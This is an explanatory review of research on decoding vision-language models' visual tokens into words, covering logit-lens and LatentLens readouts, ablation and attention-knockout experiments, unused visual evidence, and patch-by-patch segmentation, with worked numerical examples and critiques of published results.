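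In a wider sense, the space includes every state a word can take inside the language model, in any sentence and at any layer. Most visual tokens point towards a fitting region of that space from the input onward, but they are still far from being words. At layer 16, the cosine similarity to the nearest word state in some models clusters in two ranges, 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. Even at 0.4, the direction of the matching word accounts for only 0.4² = 16% of the visual token's squared length. The other 84% could hold the patch's position, its texture, further objects or nothing useful, and a list of nearest words doesn't show which.

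## Does the readout work beyond LLaVA?

Visual tokens decode to fitting words in several other vision-language models, but the share varies widely. With LatentLens, which compares visual tokens with stored word states from captions, the share ranges from about a third to almost nine in ten across six published models. The evidence is weakest for models such as Chameleon, which were trained on images and text together from the start.

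### A repeat on Qwen2-VL

Neo and colleagues repeated their logit-lens count on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba. In 253 COCO photographs, an average of 6.5% of the visual tokens decoded to the correct class name at the best layer, compared with 23.7% in LLaVA-1.5. The best layer was on average layer 25.1 of 29, about 87% of the way through the model, which is somewhat later than the 78% in LLaVA.

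The gap between 6.5% and 23.7% may come partly from how the tokens were counted. The LLaVA figure, 23.7%, is a share of the tokens on the object. Neo and colleagues describe the Qwen figure, 6.5%, as a share of "the visual tokens", although they say they followed the same method. If they counted tokens across the whole image, and the objects filled about a sixth of it as in the LLaVA test, 6.5% would correspond to as much as 39% of the tokens on the object.

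Qwen2-VL also had some matches in its early layers, where LLaVA had almost none. Neo and colleagues guess that this is because Qwen2-VL's connector, which they describe as cross-attention, gives the language model a better starting point than LLaVA's simpler MLP. They did not test this, and the two models also have different language models and training. In *LatentLens*, replacing an MLP connector with a single linear layer barely changed the share of interpretable tokens, so a more elaborate connector doesn't obviously help.

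### Larger and newer models

Krojer and colleagues applied three lenses to six published models. LatentLens scored highest on all of them when averaged across layers.

| Model | Interpretable visual tokens with LatentLens |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% |

The logit lens and the input-embedding lens typically reached 11% to 35%, although the input-embedding lens reached 70% on Molmo-72B. LatentLens averaged about 58% on the six published models. Its average over all 15 models in the study was 68%, so the nine models that the researchers built themselves must have averaged about 75%. The 68% average therefore somewhat overstates how well LatentLens works on published models.

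Krojer and colleagues attribute Molmo's high scores to its language model, which they say is OLMo and therefore closest to their own test models. This explanation is doubtful, because LatentLens worked about as well on their Llama3 and Qwen2 models as on their OLMo models. The training may matter more, since they used Molmo's recipe and caption data to train all nine of their models.

Size alone doesn't explain the low scores at the bottom of the table, since Molmo-72B is the largest of the six models and has the second-highest score. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B also belong to later generations than the smaller models from their families, so they differ in much more than size. Krojer and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why the larger models show less consistent trends across layers. For LLaVA-NeXT-34B, at least part of the problem is the lens, because the modified logit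 lens of Feucht and colleagues scored far higher on that model.

Larger models usually have more layers, and the words can appear later in them, so a layer that works well in one model is a poor default for another. *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (2024) measured what share of the words in human captions also appeared among the words decoded from visual tokens. The share rose from 0.1 at layer 10 to 0.39 at layer 32, then began to fall at around layer 33. In LLaVA-NeXT-34B, tests on video found almost no matches until about layer 40, whereas the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has only 32 layers.

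Feucht and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, also becomes readable in its late layers under the ordinary logit lens. Outsiders can't run these tests on closed commercial models, because every lens needs the model's hidden states and the logit lens also needs its unembedding matrix.

### Connectors that mix patches

Some connectors, such as InstructBLIP's, combine information from many patches. Suppose a connector computes each visual token zⱼ as a weighted sum of patch vectors xᵢ:

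zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ.

Because the unembedding matrix is linear, the logits of the mixture are the same weighted sum of the patches' logits:

W_U zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ (W_U xᵢ).

In a hypothetical image with four patches, the logits for "cat" are 8, 0, 0 and 0. A visual token that takes 70% of its content from the first patch and 10% from each of the others has a logit of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. If the cat moves to the fourth patch and the connector's attention shifts with it, the same visual token still has a logit of 5.6. So "cat" can still be read from the token, but the readout doesn't show where the cat is.

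Mixing can also hide small objects. If the other three patches each have a logit of 4 for "grass" and the connector weights all four equally, "cat" gets 2 and "grass" gets 3, so "grass" ranks first. Real connectors have several nonlinear steps, and the language model's layers change the tokens further, so the calculation only illustrates the principle.

Object names are also readable from InstructBLIP's visual tokens. For each of 5,000 images, Jiang and colleagues computed the highest probability of each of COCO's 80 object names across all visual tokens and layers. In both InstructBLIP and LLaVA, this value tended to be higher for objects in the image than for absent ones. InstructBLIP's developers trained only the connector, so object names can become readable without any change to the language model.

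The objects' locations are harder to recover. In principle, a researcher could trace an InstructBLIP token back to the image through the connector's attention weights. But if a token combined information from a cat and a sofa, both words would be mapped to both places, and the map would be blurred. A connector that merges only neighbouring patches avoids most of this problem because each visual token still corresponds to a single square of the image. The squares are larger than the original patches, so the map has a lower resolution.

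### Objects hidden behind commas

A readout can also fail because something common to many visual tokens outranks the word for the object. *When Language Overwrites Vision* explains the punctuation at layers 26 to 28 this way. The researchers recovered object words in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by removing a few directions they had derived from text.

The researchers found the directions by converting the tokens in captions from the training data to vectors and running a principal component analysis on them. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The top directions were almost the same across several caption datasets, but the lower ones varied. The researchers concluded that the top directions reflect general statistics of language rather than the content of particular captions.

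They then removed these directions from each visual token v:

v′ = v − Σᵢ ((v − m) · uᵢ) uᵢ,

where m is the average of the text vectors and each uᵢ is one of the top directions, with length 1. The formula sets the token's value along each direction to the text average, so all visual tokens end up with the same value there. Whatever distinguished them along those directions is lost, and everything at right angles to them stays the same.

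In a two-dimensional example, let v = (5, 1), m = (1, 0) and u = (1, 0). The amount to remove is (v − m) · u = 4, which gives v′ = (1, 1).

| Vocabulary entry | Row of W_U | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma | (1, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| bench | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The logit for "bench" hasn't changed. It ranks first only because the comma has dropped.

The published examples show the same kind of change. One patch's readout went from "a" to "doorway" and another's from "in" to "man". However, the examples cover only 11 patches from four images, with no success rate for a larger sample. They also don't compare the results with removing the same number of random directions, which would show whether the effect depends on the directions being text-derived.

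A larger test supports the claim that these directions obscure object information. The researchers trained linear classifiers to recognise COCO's 80 object classes from the visual tokens at each layer, and accuracy was higher throughout the network after they removed the directions. Deleting directions can't add information, so the object information was evidently already in the tokens. A linear classifier could in principle learn to ignore the directions, but the researchers used a penalty that keeps the classifier's weights small, and large, uninformative variation can then reduce accuracy.

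It is less clear that *When Language Overwrites Vision* is right to attribute the punctuation to a language bias. One of the decoded entries is a special marker from the Qwen vocabulary, so at least some examples apparently come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its language model has 28 layers, which would make layers 26 to 28 the last three. The punctuation may therefore be a next-word prediction, and the removed directions may carry much of that prediction. Images of printed words could help test this. If a token over the word "couch" decoded to "potato" before the directions were removed and to "couch" afterwards, that would support the prediction explanation.

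Under either explanation, counts based only on the top-ranked word probably miss some objects. These counts include Neo and colleagues' figures for both models. Veikherman and colleagues compared each attribute word only with its rivals, which avoids direct competition with punctuation.

The result also affects how to interpret similarity scores. Krojer and colleagues take a visual token's closeness to word states as a sign that the token is interpretable, whereas *When Language Overwrites Vision* treats part of the overlap with text as a distraction. Both can be right, because a visual token may share one component with text in general and another with the particular word that fits its patch.

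### Video

A video model usually samples several frames and divides each into patches, so 16 frames with 576 patches each would yield 9,216 visual tokens. In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to such tokens in models from the LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families. They selected videos in which people handle objects or perform a sequence of actions, and measured for how many tokens on the relevant object the lens ranked the target word, which named an object or an action, first.

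The match was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle to late layers and then levelled off. It rose much more on object tokens than on control tokens, so a general drift towards common object names is unlikely to explain the rise.

However, Zhang and colleagues kept only videos for which the model answered correctly at first but failed once they masked the object. The results therefore show when words become readable in videos the model handles well, but not how often they do so in ordinary footage.

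Across successive frames of a video of a person getting up, one position still decoded to words related to "sitting" after the movement had begun, and words related to "standing" replaced them only gradually. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a frame-by-frame description of the person's posture, with no robust representation of the change itself.

The delay may have another cause. In a language model with a causal mask, tokens from a later frame can attend to earlier frames, so some of the "sitting" may have come from those earlier frames. This is also a single example, and a model could represent the transition in a form that doesn't decode to "standing up" at any one position.

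The order of the frames affects the answers. When Zhang and colleagues reversed videos that the models had understood, Qwen2.5-VL still answered 79.4% of the questions correctly, but the two LLaVA-OneVision versions answered only about 54% correctly. The models must therefore use some information about order, even though the decoded words in the example mostly describe the current frame.

### Audio

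There is much less evidence for sound. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* applied the logit lens to SALMONN, a language model that accepts audio, and found that its hidden states in the intermediate layers resembled English words that fit the audio, much as in LLaVA. The published example illustrates the effect but doesn't show how often it occurs.

Sounds are harder to test than foreign languages. For Chinese text, the researchers could compare an English word with its Chinese equivalent, because both are in the vocabulary. A barking dog has no vocabulary entry of its own in such a model. For inputs of this kind, they test whether the hidden state is more similar to that of a matching description than to that of an unrelated one:

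sim(sound, matching text) > sim(sound, unrelated text).

They report evidence of a shared space for audio as well as the other data types. This supports the idea that the model represents sound and text together, but it doesn't show that a given audio token decodes to the correct word. For example, a hidden state can be slightly closer to "a dog barks" than to "a car passes" even when its top-ranked vocabulary entry is a comma.

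### Models trained on images and text from the start

All the models above attach an image or audio encoder to a language model already trained on text. Other models are trained on several kinds of data from the start. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes how Chameleon, a model from Meta, turns images into discrete codes and adds 8,192 of them to its vocabulary. A single loss function then covers both words and image codes.

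Unlike LLaVA's visual tokens, an image position in Chameleon is trained to predict the next image code, so its hidden state should move towards that code's row in the unembedding matrix. Applying the logit lens over the full vocabulary may therefore return an image code that means nothing to a human reader. Restricting the readout to text entries would remove the codes, but the best remaining word may still be a poor match.

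*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* reports weak results on Chameleon. The patches matched the labels of the objects in them at only one middle layer, and the effect was not statistically significant.

Perhaps there is little object information at those positions to decode. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) tested for it without using the vocabulary, by checking whether images with similar hidden states at a given position also belonged to the same class. In Chameleon and Emu3, the marker that ends the image scored high across layers, while the positions inside the image scored close to zero. In LLaVA, most of the information was at the positions inside the image. A patch-by-patch readout of Chameleon may therefore fail even with a better lens. Decoding the end marker could show what is in the image, but not where it is.

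*The Narrow Gate* found substantial information at the image positions of Janus and VILA-U, which can both generate and interpret images, so the ability to do both doesn't seem to be the deciding factor. The paper suggests that the result for Janus may be due to how it encodes images.

Few studies have directly tested vocabulary decoding on natively multimodal models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) listed such tests as a possible use of the logit lens, and in 2026 Krojer and colleagues still described these models as a future application of LatentLens. A useful experiment would decode both the image positions and the end marker, and rank words separately from image codes.

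## Does the model use what its visual tokens decode to?

LLaVA's answers depend heavily on the visual tokens that cover an object, but it is much less certain that the answers depend on the words those tokens decode to. Decoding "dog" from a visual token shows that the token carries information about a dog. The model could still base its answer on another component of the same hidden state, an earlier layer, or other positions.

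*CueClash* (2026), a test of how vision-language models judge depth in pictures, shows that much of the information decodable from a model's hidden states may never reach its output. A linear regression on the hidden states of two models recovered far more about depth than the maps the models drew. It predicted depth from the language model's input with an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect prediction. To find out whether a model uses such information, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether the answer changes.

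### Removing an object's visual tokens

Before the first layer of LLaVA-1.5's language model, Neo and colleagues replaced selected visual tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 ImageNet images.

Most of the tests used COCO photographs with one small target object and fewer than four labelled objects in total. A photograph was kept only if LLaVA failed to find the target when it was covered with noise, which left 4,318 photographs. This filter removes objects that the model can guess from the scene, such as a keyboard in front of a monitor. The results therefore describe only objects that the model has to see.

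The model had three tasks: describe the image, answer "Is there a [object] in this image?", and answer questions about 100 hand-picked images, such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Visual tokens replaced (average number) | Descriptions | Yes/no answers | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.33 | 15.38 | 33.33 |
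| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.79 | 51.28 | 86.67 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours (60) | 76.92 | 64.10 | 92.22 |
| Highest gradient scores (40) | 48.72 | 35.90 | 50.00 |
| Random (40) | 2.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unusually long vectors (3.1) | 5.13 | 0.00 | 3.33 |

Replacing 40 random tokens barely affected the model's descriptions, while replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours made most of the correct descriptions wrong. The neighbours matter because the image encoder spreads some of the object's information to tokens outside its outline. The few tokens with unusually long vectors, discussed earlier as attention sinks, hardly matter for these tasks.

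The gradient scores are the most demanding comparison because they estimate how much each token contributes to the answer. Neo and colleagues computed them for the answer "Yes" to the yes/no question, which puts them at a disadvantage on the other two tasks. But choosing tokens by location also worked better than choosing them by gradient score on the yes/no task, with fewer tokens replaced.

The LLaVA-1.5 figures probably come from far fewer than 4,318 images. Outside the random baseline, every percentage for descriptions and yes/no answers is a multiple of 1/39 (71.79% is 28/39, and 51.28% is 20/39). If the sample was 39 images, the lead over the gradient method on yes/no answers is only six images, though the lead over random tokens is too large for the small sample to matter. The evidence for the lead over the gradient method is stronger in LLaVA-Phi, which has a different language model.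 Its yes/no percentages fit a sample of 488 images, and ablating the object tokens and their neighbours eliminated 86.48% of its correct answers, compared with 26.64% for the 40 gradient-chosen tokens.

So the information about an object enters the language model mostly at the object's own location. This doesn't show that the model uses the decoded word, because replacing a token with an average one removes everything it held, including texture and other details no vocabulary entry describes. Removing only the component linked to an object's name comes closer to testing the word itself, and it can delete the object from a caption.

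### Which layers pass the object on to the answer?

The model produces its next word from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, so information about the object has to get there through attention. Attention knockout blocks attention from the last position to the chosen visual tokens by setting the mask value M between them to −∞, as the causal mask does for later positions. It leaves all other connections intact.

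Neo and colleagues blocked attention in groups of about ten layers and asked their 100 open questions again. A score of 1.00 means blocking had no effect, and 0.00 means every answer became wrong.

| Visual tokens hidden from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
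| All other visual tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Blocking the object's tokens hurts performance most in layers 15 to 24. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model extracts information about the object directly from its tokens in these layers, and takes in the wider scene in the early layers. A similar test on LLaVA-Phi-3 showed the same pattern for the object.

However, the model kept two thirds of its performance even when the last position could not attend to the object in any layer. Replacing the tokens in the same region had made 86.67% of the answers to these questions wrong, so much of the information must reach the answer indirectly. The most likely route is through the words of the question, since they can attend to the image and the last position can attend to them. Blocking attention to the bottom row of visual tokens, where earlier research had suggested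 the model collects a summary, had no effect (1.00 in every group of layers).

### Late updates that barely affect the answer

Neo and colleagues found that visual tokens decoded to words best at layer 25.7 on average, slightly after the layers where blocking hurt performance most. This suggests that the words are clearest after the model has already extracted much of the information it uses.

In *Attend, Transform, or Silence*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the late layers of LLaVA-1.5 by freezing its visual tokens after layer 24, without retraining the model. The text could still attend to the visual tokens, whose hidden states no longer changed. Scores fell by 0.8 points on general questions and 1.0 on reading text, and rose by 0.5 on a test of whether objects are present. In Qwen3-VL-8B, no score on the same four benchmarks changed by more than 0.3 points.

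They also estimated how strongly each layer's updates affect the answer. If ΔV is the change in the visual tokens at one layer, and J describes how the final hidden state at the last prompt position responds to small changes in those tokens, then

effect on the answer state ≈ J · ΔV.

In LLaVA-1.5, the updates grew sharply after layer 24 while their estimated effect kept shrinking. Luo and colleagues call such updates "answer-silent". This would fit the earlier suggestion that the late layers turn visual tokens into next-word predictions, which no other position needs.

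The freezing test leaves open whether the model needs the updates before layer 24. By that point, many object names are probably already readable.

### Models trained without the updates

Fan and colleagues trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which the language model's layers only partly update the visual tokens. Attention no longer changes these tokens in one version, and the MLPs no longer change them in the other. Text positions can still attend to the image in both.

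| Version | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| One kind of update removed | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| The other kind removed | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |

The rows don't specify which kind of update was removed because the paper's tables disagree. In the main table, the score drops to 37.2 when attention is removed, but the detailed table attributes that drop to removing the MLPs. Either way, the removal barely hurt performance on general questions and hallucination tests, but it did hurt performance on locating objects.

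Fan and colleagues conclude that the language model's own processing of visual tokens is redundant for most standard tasks. But they removed only one kind of update at a time and retrained the model each time, so the original LLaVA may still rely on this processing.

Other researchers disagree about which updates matter. *Look Less, Reason More* (2026) argues that in deep layers attention among visual tokens becomes redundant but the MLPs remain essential. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models* (2026) replaced the updates with fixed neutral vectors, without retraining, and found that early and late layers often need little visual computation and that most of the relevant computation happens in the middle layers. The effect of skipping updates also depends on the model. When Luo and colleagues skipped attention, MLP updates or both in 20 selected layers, Qwen3-VL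 kept 99.5% of its average performance, while the older Qwen2.5-VL kept 95.0%.

The task may matter even more. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed all visual tokens after a chosen layer, so that later layers could no longer attend to the image. Single-token answers held up fairly well. Captions got much worse when the tokens were removed early, and approached their normal quality only when the tokens were kept until the later layers. This makes sense because a model writing a caption has to use the image again for each new word.

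In another test, Ghosh and colleagues kept the visual tokens but replaced their hidden states at a later layer with those from an earlier one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions kept almost exactly the same meaning, even when the two layers were far apart. But swaps between the most distant layers are the least informative, because they have to happen late, when the text positions may already hold much of the information needed for the caption. Together, these tests suggest that a model can need access to its visual tokens for many layers without needing those tokens to change much.

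### What a sharper readout can mean

If the updates matter so little for many tasks, a decoded word may become clearer with depth only because the hidden state has moved closer to the format that the unembedding matrix decodes, rather than because the model is gaining information about the object.

The information a visual token decodes to can differ from the information the model uses. Suppose a visual token has two coordinates, and the attention heads that contribute to the answer use only the first, while the token's decoded logit for "cat" depends only on the second.

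| Layer | Hidden state | What the attention heads receive | Logit for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (5, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| 25 | (5, 4) | 5 | 4 |

The logit lens shows a clear rise, but the answer would be the same if the token had not changed after layer 15. The two directions probably overlap in a real model, but nobody has measured by how much in LLaVA.

Neo and colleagues favour a different account, based on earlier research on text models. When a text model is asked about a fact, its MLPs first enrich the subject's hidden state, and attention then moves the result to the last position. The timing in LLaVA roughly fits, since blocking attention to the object hurts performance most in the middle-to-late layers. But if the enrichment were essential, the version trained without MLP updates should have struggled with general questions, unless retraining taught it to compensate. Decoding that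 version's visual tokens would help, because if they never come to resemble words and the model still answers well, the words aren't necessary.

In the picture of apples, replacing the tokens that decode to number words left the model's description unchanged, but the number words reappeared at the same positions. Since the experiment didn't remove them, it can't show whether the model uses them.

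### Wrong answers despite readable evidence

Another way to separate what is readable from what the model uses is to study its mistakes. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often a model answers wrongly even though its internal states contain the evidence for the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of a named object in the photographs from their attribute tests, listing the possible answers in random order. LLaVA answered 39.2% of the questions incorrectly.

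Their probe, VELens, reports evidence only if an attribute check and an object check both succeed. The attribute check is the trained classifier described earlier, which relies on how the correct word ranks against competing words. The object check must distinguish the object's region from the rest of the image.

For the object check, attention from the object's name in the question to the object's region worked better than vocabulary rankings, with an AUROC of 1.00 versus 0.90 in LLaVA and 0.96 versus 0.81 in Qwen. The best combined probe uses attention for the object and rankings for the attribute, so it is only partly a vocabulary readout. It reaches 0.95 in LLaVA and 0.91 in Qwen. The rankings were clearly useful for the attribute, since a combined probe that used each word's highest probability without comparing it with rival words reached at most 0.80.

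The researchers found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. They call these errors utilization failures and conclude that the main bottleneck is using visual information rather than encoding it.

### How firm are the bounds?

A probe can detect evidence that isn't there, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let u be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, and m the share in which the probe detects none. They then added moderate noise to the object, weak enough to leave the correct answer visible, and measured n, the share in which the probe now detected none.

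They assume that the probe comes up empty at least as often when evidence is truly absent as it does on the noisy images. Errors without evidence make up 1 − u of the total, so

m ≥ n(1 − u), and therefore u ≥ 1 − m/n.

For LLaVA, m is 15.6%. The published bound of 77.5% implies that n is about 69%, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%. A corresponding upper bound uses images with a blurred background to make the object stand out, but the blur changed the results so little that this bound is not very informative.

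The lower bound depends on the noise test correctly estimating how often the probe finds evidence of colour where there is none. The test may underestimate this because noise hides the object's identity as well as its colour. If a model recognises a fire truck but fails to encode its colour, "red" may still rank high because fire trucks are usually red. By the same formula, the share for LLaVA would fall below half only if the probe wrongly found evidence in more than 69% of the cases that had none. For Qwen, the threshold is 40%, so the conclusion is considerably safer for LLaVA.

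Another problem is that the correct word can pass the attribute check without outranking every rival. Suppose a sand-coloured chair is labelled "yellow", and its tokens rank "brown" first, "yellow" second and the other nine colours lower. "Yellow" outranks 90% of its rivals, so it may well pass. If it does and the model answers "brown", the evidence for "yellow" counts as unused, even though the model arguably used the strongest evidence it had. Veikherman and colleagues don't report how often the model's wrong answer would pass the same check.

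Some errors may also come from a general preference for certain answers. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), which studies how vision-language models compare regions in two images, warns that the gap between probe and answer is not evidence of a deeper failure if correcting such output biases closes it. Veikherman and colleagues shuffled the options, which controls for their order but not for a tendency to say "white" or "wood". Their estimates still show that the right answer is often recoverable when the model is wrong, but it is less clear how many of those errors involve a failure to look up visual evidence.

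### Directing attention to the object

Veikherman and colleagues also tested whether the model could make better use of the evidence. In every layer, they added 2 to the attention scores from the text to the object's visual tokens. This multiplies the weight of each of these tokens by e², or about 7.4, before the softmax normalises the weights.

The change corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence, compared with 12% of the others. It also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates supports the diagnosis, because more attention should help most where there is evidence to find. But part of the difference may arise because errors with detectable evidence involve larger or clearer objects, which are easier to correct anyway. About three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so too little attention to the right place can't be the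 whole problem. The method also needs to know where the object is, so it doesn't work as a correction tool by itself.

In some errors, the evidence appears to get lost later. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images in which the number of items differs from the familiar one, such as a dog with five legs. It probed the last prompt position, where the answer forms, rather than the visual tokens. When two Qwen models wrongly gave the familiar number, a probe at some intermediate layer had assigned the true number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of errors for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion one. In later layers, the familiar number overtook the true one.

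The probes were trained, so they may have detected a signal that the model doesn't use. But if the true count had already reached the last position, more attention to the image would not necessarily have helped, because the model's prior about the object outweighed the visual evidence already there.

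## Can patch-by-patch decoding locate objects in an image?

Patch-by-patch decoding can locate objects, but only coarsely. In pictures with one main object, a map decoded from LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens separates the object from the background much better than the model's attention does, and about as well as a method that uses only the image encoder. Photographs with many objects are harder, and models trained for segmentation produce far more accurate outlines.

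### From a word's probability to a mask

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea in October 2024 as zero-shot segmentation, which means marking an object's pixels with a model that nobody trained for that task. LLaVA first names the object in the picture. The researchers then apply the logit lens to all 576 visual tokens and keep, for each token i, the highest probability that the name reaches at any layer l:

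mᵢ = maxₗ p(name | token i, layer l).

They average the values if the name consists of several vocabulary entries. The results form a 24-by-24 map, which they enlarge to the size of the image. Pixels above a threshold count as object and the rest as background.

The simplest way to score such a mask is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels on which it matches a human annotator's outline. Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter and divides the area shared by the mask and the true region by the total area they cover together. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over classes, which in a two-way task are usually object and background.

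Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the object covers 20, and the mask marks 25, 15 of them on the object. The mask correctly labels those 15 pixels and 70 background pixels, so its accuracy is 85%. The IoU is 15/30 = 0.50 for the object and 70/85 = 0.82 for the background, so the mIoU is 0.66. An empty mask would still get an accuracy of 80% and an mIoU of 0.40, so a mask can score well above zero on both measures without finding any of the object.

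Both measures depend on the threshold, whereas average precision (AP) covers all thresholds. As the threshold falls, the mask grows. At each step k, precision P is the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall R is the share of the object's pixels that the mask has found:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ.

Suppose an object has only two pixels, and the four highest-scoring pixels are, in order, object, background, object and background. AP is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. mAP is the mean AP over images or classes.

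### Better than attention, level with the image encoder

Jiang and colleagues used ImageNet-segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. All scores are percentages.

| Source of the map | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in LLaVA's language model | 67.28 | 39.27 | 73.96 |
| Attention in CLIP, the image encoder | 69.81 | 45.19 | 77.30 |
| Patch contributions in CLIP | 75.57 | 53.60 | 80.22 |
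| Logit lens on LLaVA's visual tokens | 76.16 | 54.26 | 79.90 |

The logit lens beats LLaVA's attention by 15 points of mIoU. That baseline is weak, however, since even the encoder's raw attention does better.

The closest competitor is the patch decomposition of Gandelsman and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues list it as TextSpan, which is actually a related algorithm for labelling attention heads. The logit lens scores higher by less than one point on two measures and slightly lower on mAP. Gandelsman and colleagues reported 75.21, 54.50 and 81.61 in their own test with a different version of CLIP, so the logit lens's small lead isn't reliable.

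LLaVA's language model therefore seems to add little spatial information to what the encoder provides. Equal scores don't prove this, because the two methods could succeed on different images. The comparison may also favour the encoder, since Gandelsman and colleagues give their method the correct class name, while LLaVA has to name the object itself.

He, Kim and Akata (2026) provide more direct evidence in *VisLens*. They trained a small network, a nonlinear version of the tuned lens, to translate early hidden states into the final layer's format before decoding them. On small COCO objects, they compared decoding at the language model's input with decoding at its last layer.

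| Measure | Input, with translation | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Objects whose name or a synonym appears in an overlapping cell | 56.7% | 58.2% |
| Objects that fit entirely into the resulting crop | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| Average share of the object's box inside the crop | 64.1% | 65.3% |

The translator processes each visual token separately, so it can't move information from one patch to another. Almost all the location information in the words decoded from the last layer must therefore have been in the right tokens before the language model started.

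### What a single-object test leaves out

Each cell of LLaVA-1.5's map covers 14 by 14 pixels, which limits the accuracy of any outline. If a square object is five cells wide and lies half a cell off the grid in both directions, the best selection of whole cells matches it with an IoU of only 0.73. For an object 20 cells wide with the same offset, the limit is 0.91. The loss is greatest for small objects, though smoothly enlarging the map can recover some of it.

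Measured accuracy also depends on the word used for each class. In a harder test, Jiang and colleagues decoded about 56,000 patches from COCO photographs and found the correct class among the top three predictions for 32.7% of them, compared with 3.75% for three random guesses among COCO's 80 classes. The rate was 92.0% for toilets but 0.5% for people. They suspect that patches showing people decode to more specific words, such as "doctor", "skier" or "girl". People account for about a fifth of the patches, and without them the overall rate would be about 41%.

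A blank map for "person" may therefore mean only that the user chose the wrong word. Li and colleagues reduce this problem in their maps of LLaVA-1.5 by using a set of keywords that includes the names of an object's main parts, but someone has to compile that set for every object.

Names that split into several vocabulary entries cause a different problem. The probabilities at one position in one layer add up to 1, so the average probability of the two entries in a two-part name can't exceed 0.5 there, however clearly the patch shows the object. A fixed threshold that works for "cat" may therefore be too high for a two-part name. Jiang and colleagues also note that some fragments occur in many different words, which adds noise.

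Object outlines also blur because the image encoder spreads information about an object to adjacent patches. Information can also end up much further from the object. Feucht and colleagues suspect that some visual tokens act as registers, where the model stores general information about the whole image. Such a token can decode to an object's name even if its patch is in an unrelated corner of the image.

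Feucht and colleagues repeated the segmentation test on 512 COCO photographs with Qwen3-VL, a more recent model. They looked for every labelled object whose name is a single vocabulary entry, and compared the ordinary logit lens with their modified lens, which they built from text-reading attention heads.

| Map | mIoU, 8B model | mAP, 8B model | mIoU, 2B model | mAP, 2B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
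| Ordinary logit lens | 0.161 | 0.374 | 0.223 | 0.462 |
| Modified lens | 0.190 | 0.407 | 0.249 | 0.463 |
| Modified lens built from random heads | 0.167 | 0.302 | 0.157 | 0.224 |

These scores aren't comparable with the 54.26% on ImageNet, because COCO photographs contain more and smaller objects, and because Feucht and colleagues averaged over objects and scored whole tokens instead of pixels. The results within the table are modest. On the larger model, the ordinary logit lens had a slightly lower mIoU than the version built from random heads, but a higher mAP.

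Individual maps can still be specific. In a picture with a mobile phone and a landline, the modified lens picked out both phones for the English word "phone". A Chinese word for mobile phones picked out only the mobile, and one used mostly for landlines picked out only the landline.

### Matching the answer instead of a word

When the image precedes the question, a map for a single word also can't depend on the question. If a doll and a pillow are both brown, the map for "brown" marks both, whichever one the user asked about.

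*Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing visual tokens with the hidden states of the model's answer. Because the answer comes after the question, its hidden states can reflect which object the word "brown" describes. Averaging them also gives one vector for an answer with several parts, such as "Big Ben". The method computes the cosine similarity between this vector and each visual token at every layer, then keeps the highest value for each token.

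Another version of the method returns a box. For every possible rectangle on the grid, it averages the hidden states of the visual tokens inside and compares the average with the answer's vector. It then returns the rectangle whose average is most similar. A 24-by-24 grid contains 90,000 such rectangles.

Phukan and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B and InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B on two sets of questions with the evidence marked in each image. TextVQA-X has 3,620 questions about text in images, and VizWiz-G has 1,131 questions from people with visual impairments. The new maps consistently beat those from the logit lens, but the paper reports only precision-recall curves, so the average gain is hard to state. Text in images is also difficult for the logit lens because long answers split into many vocabulary entries.

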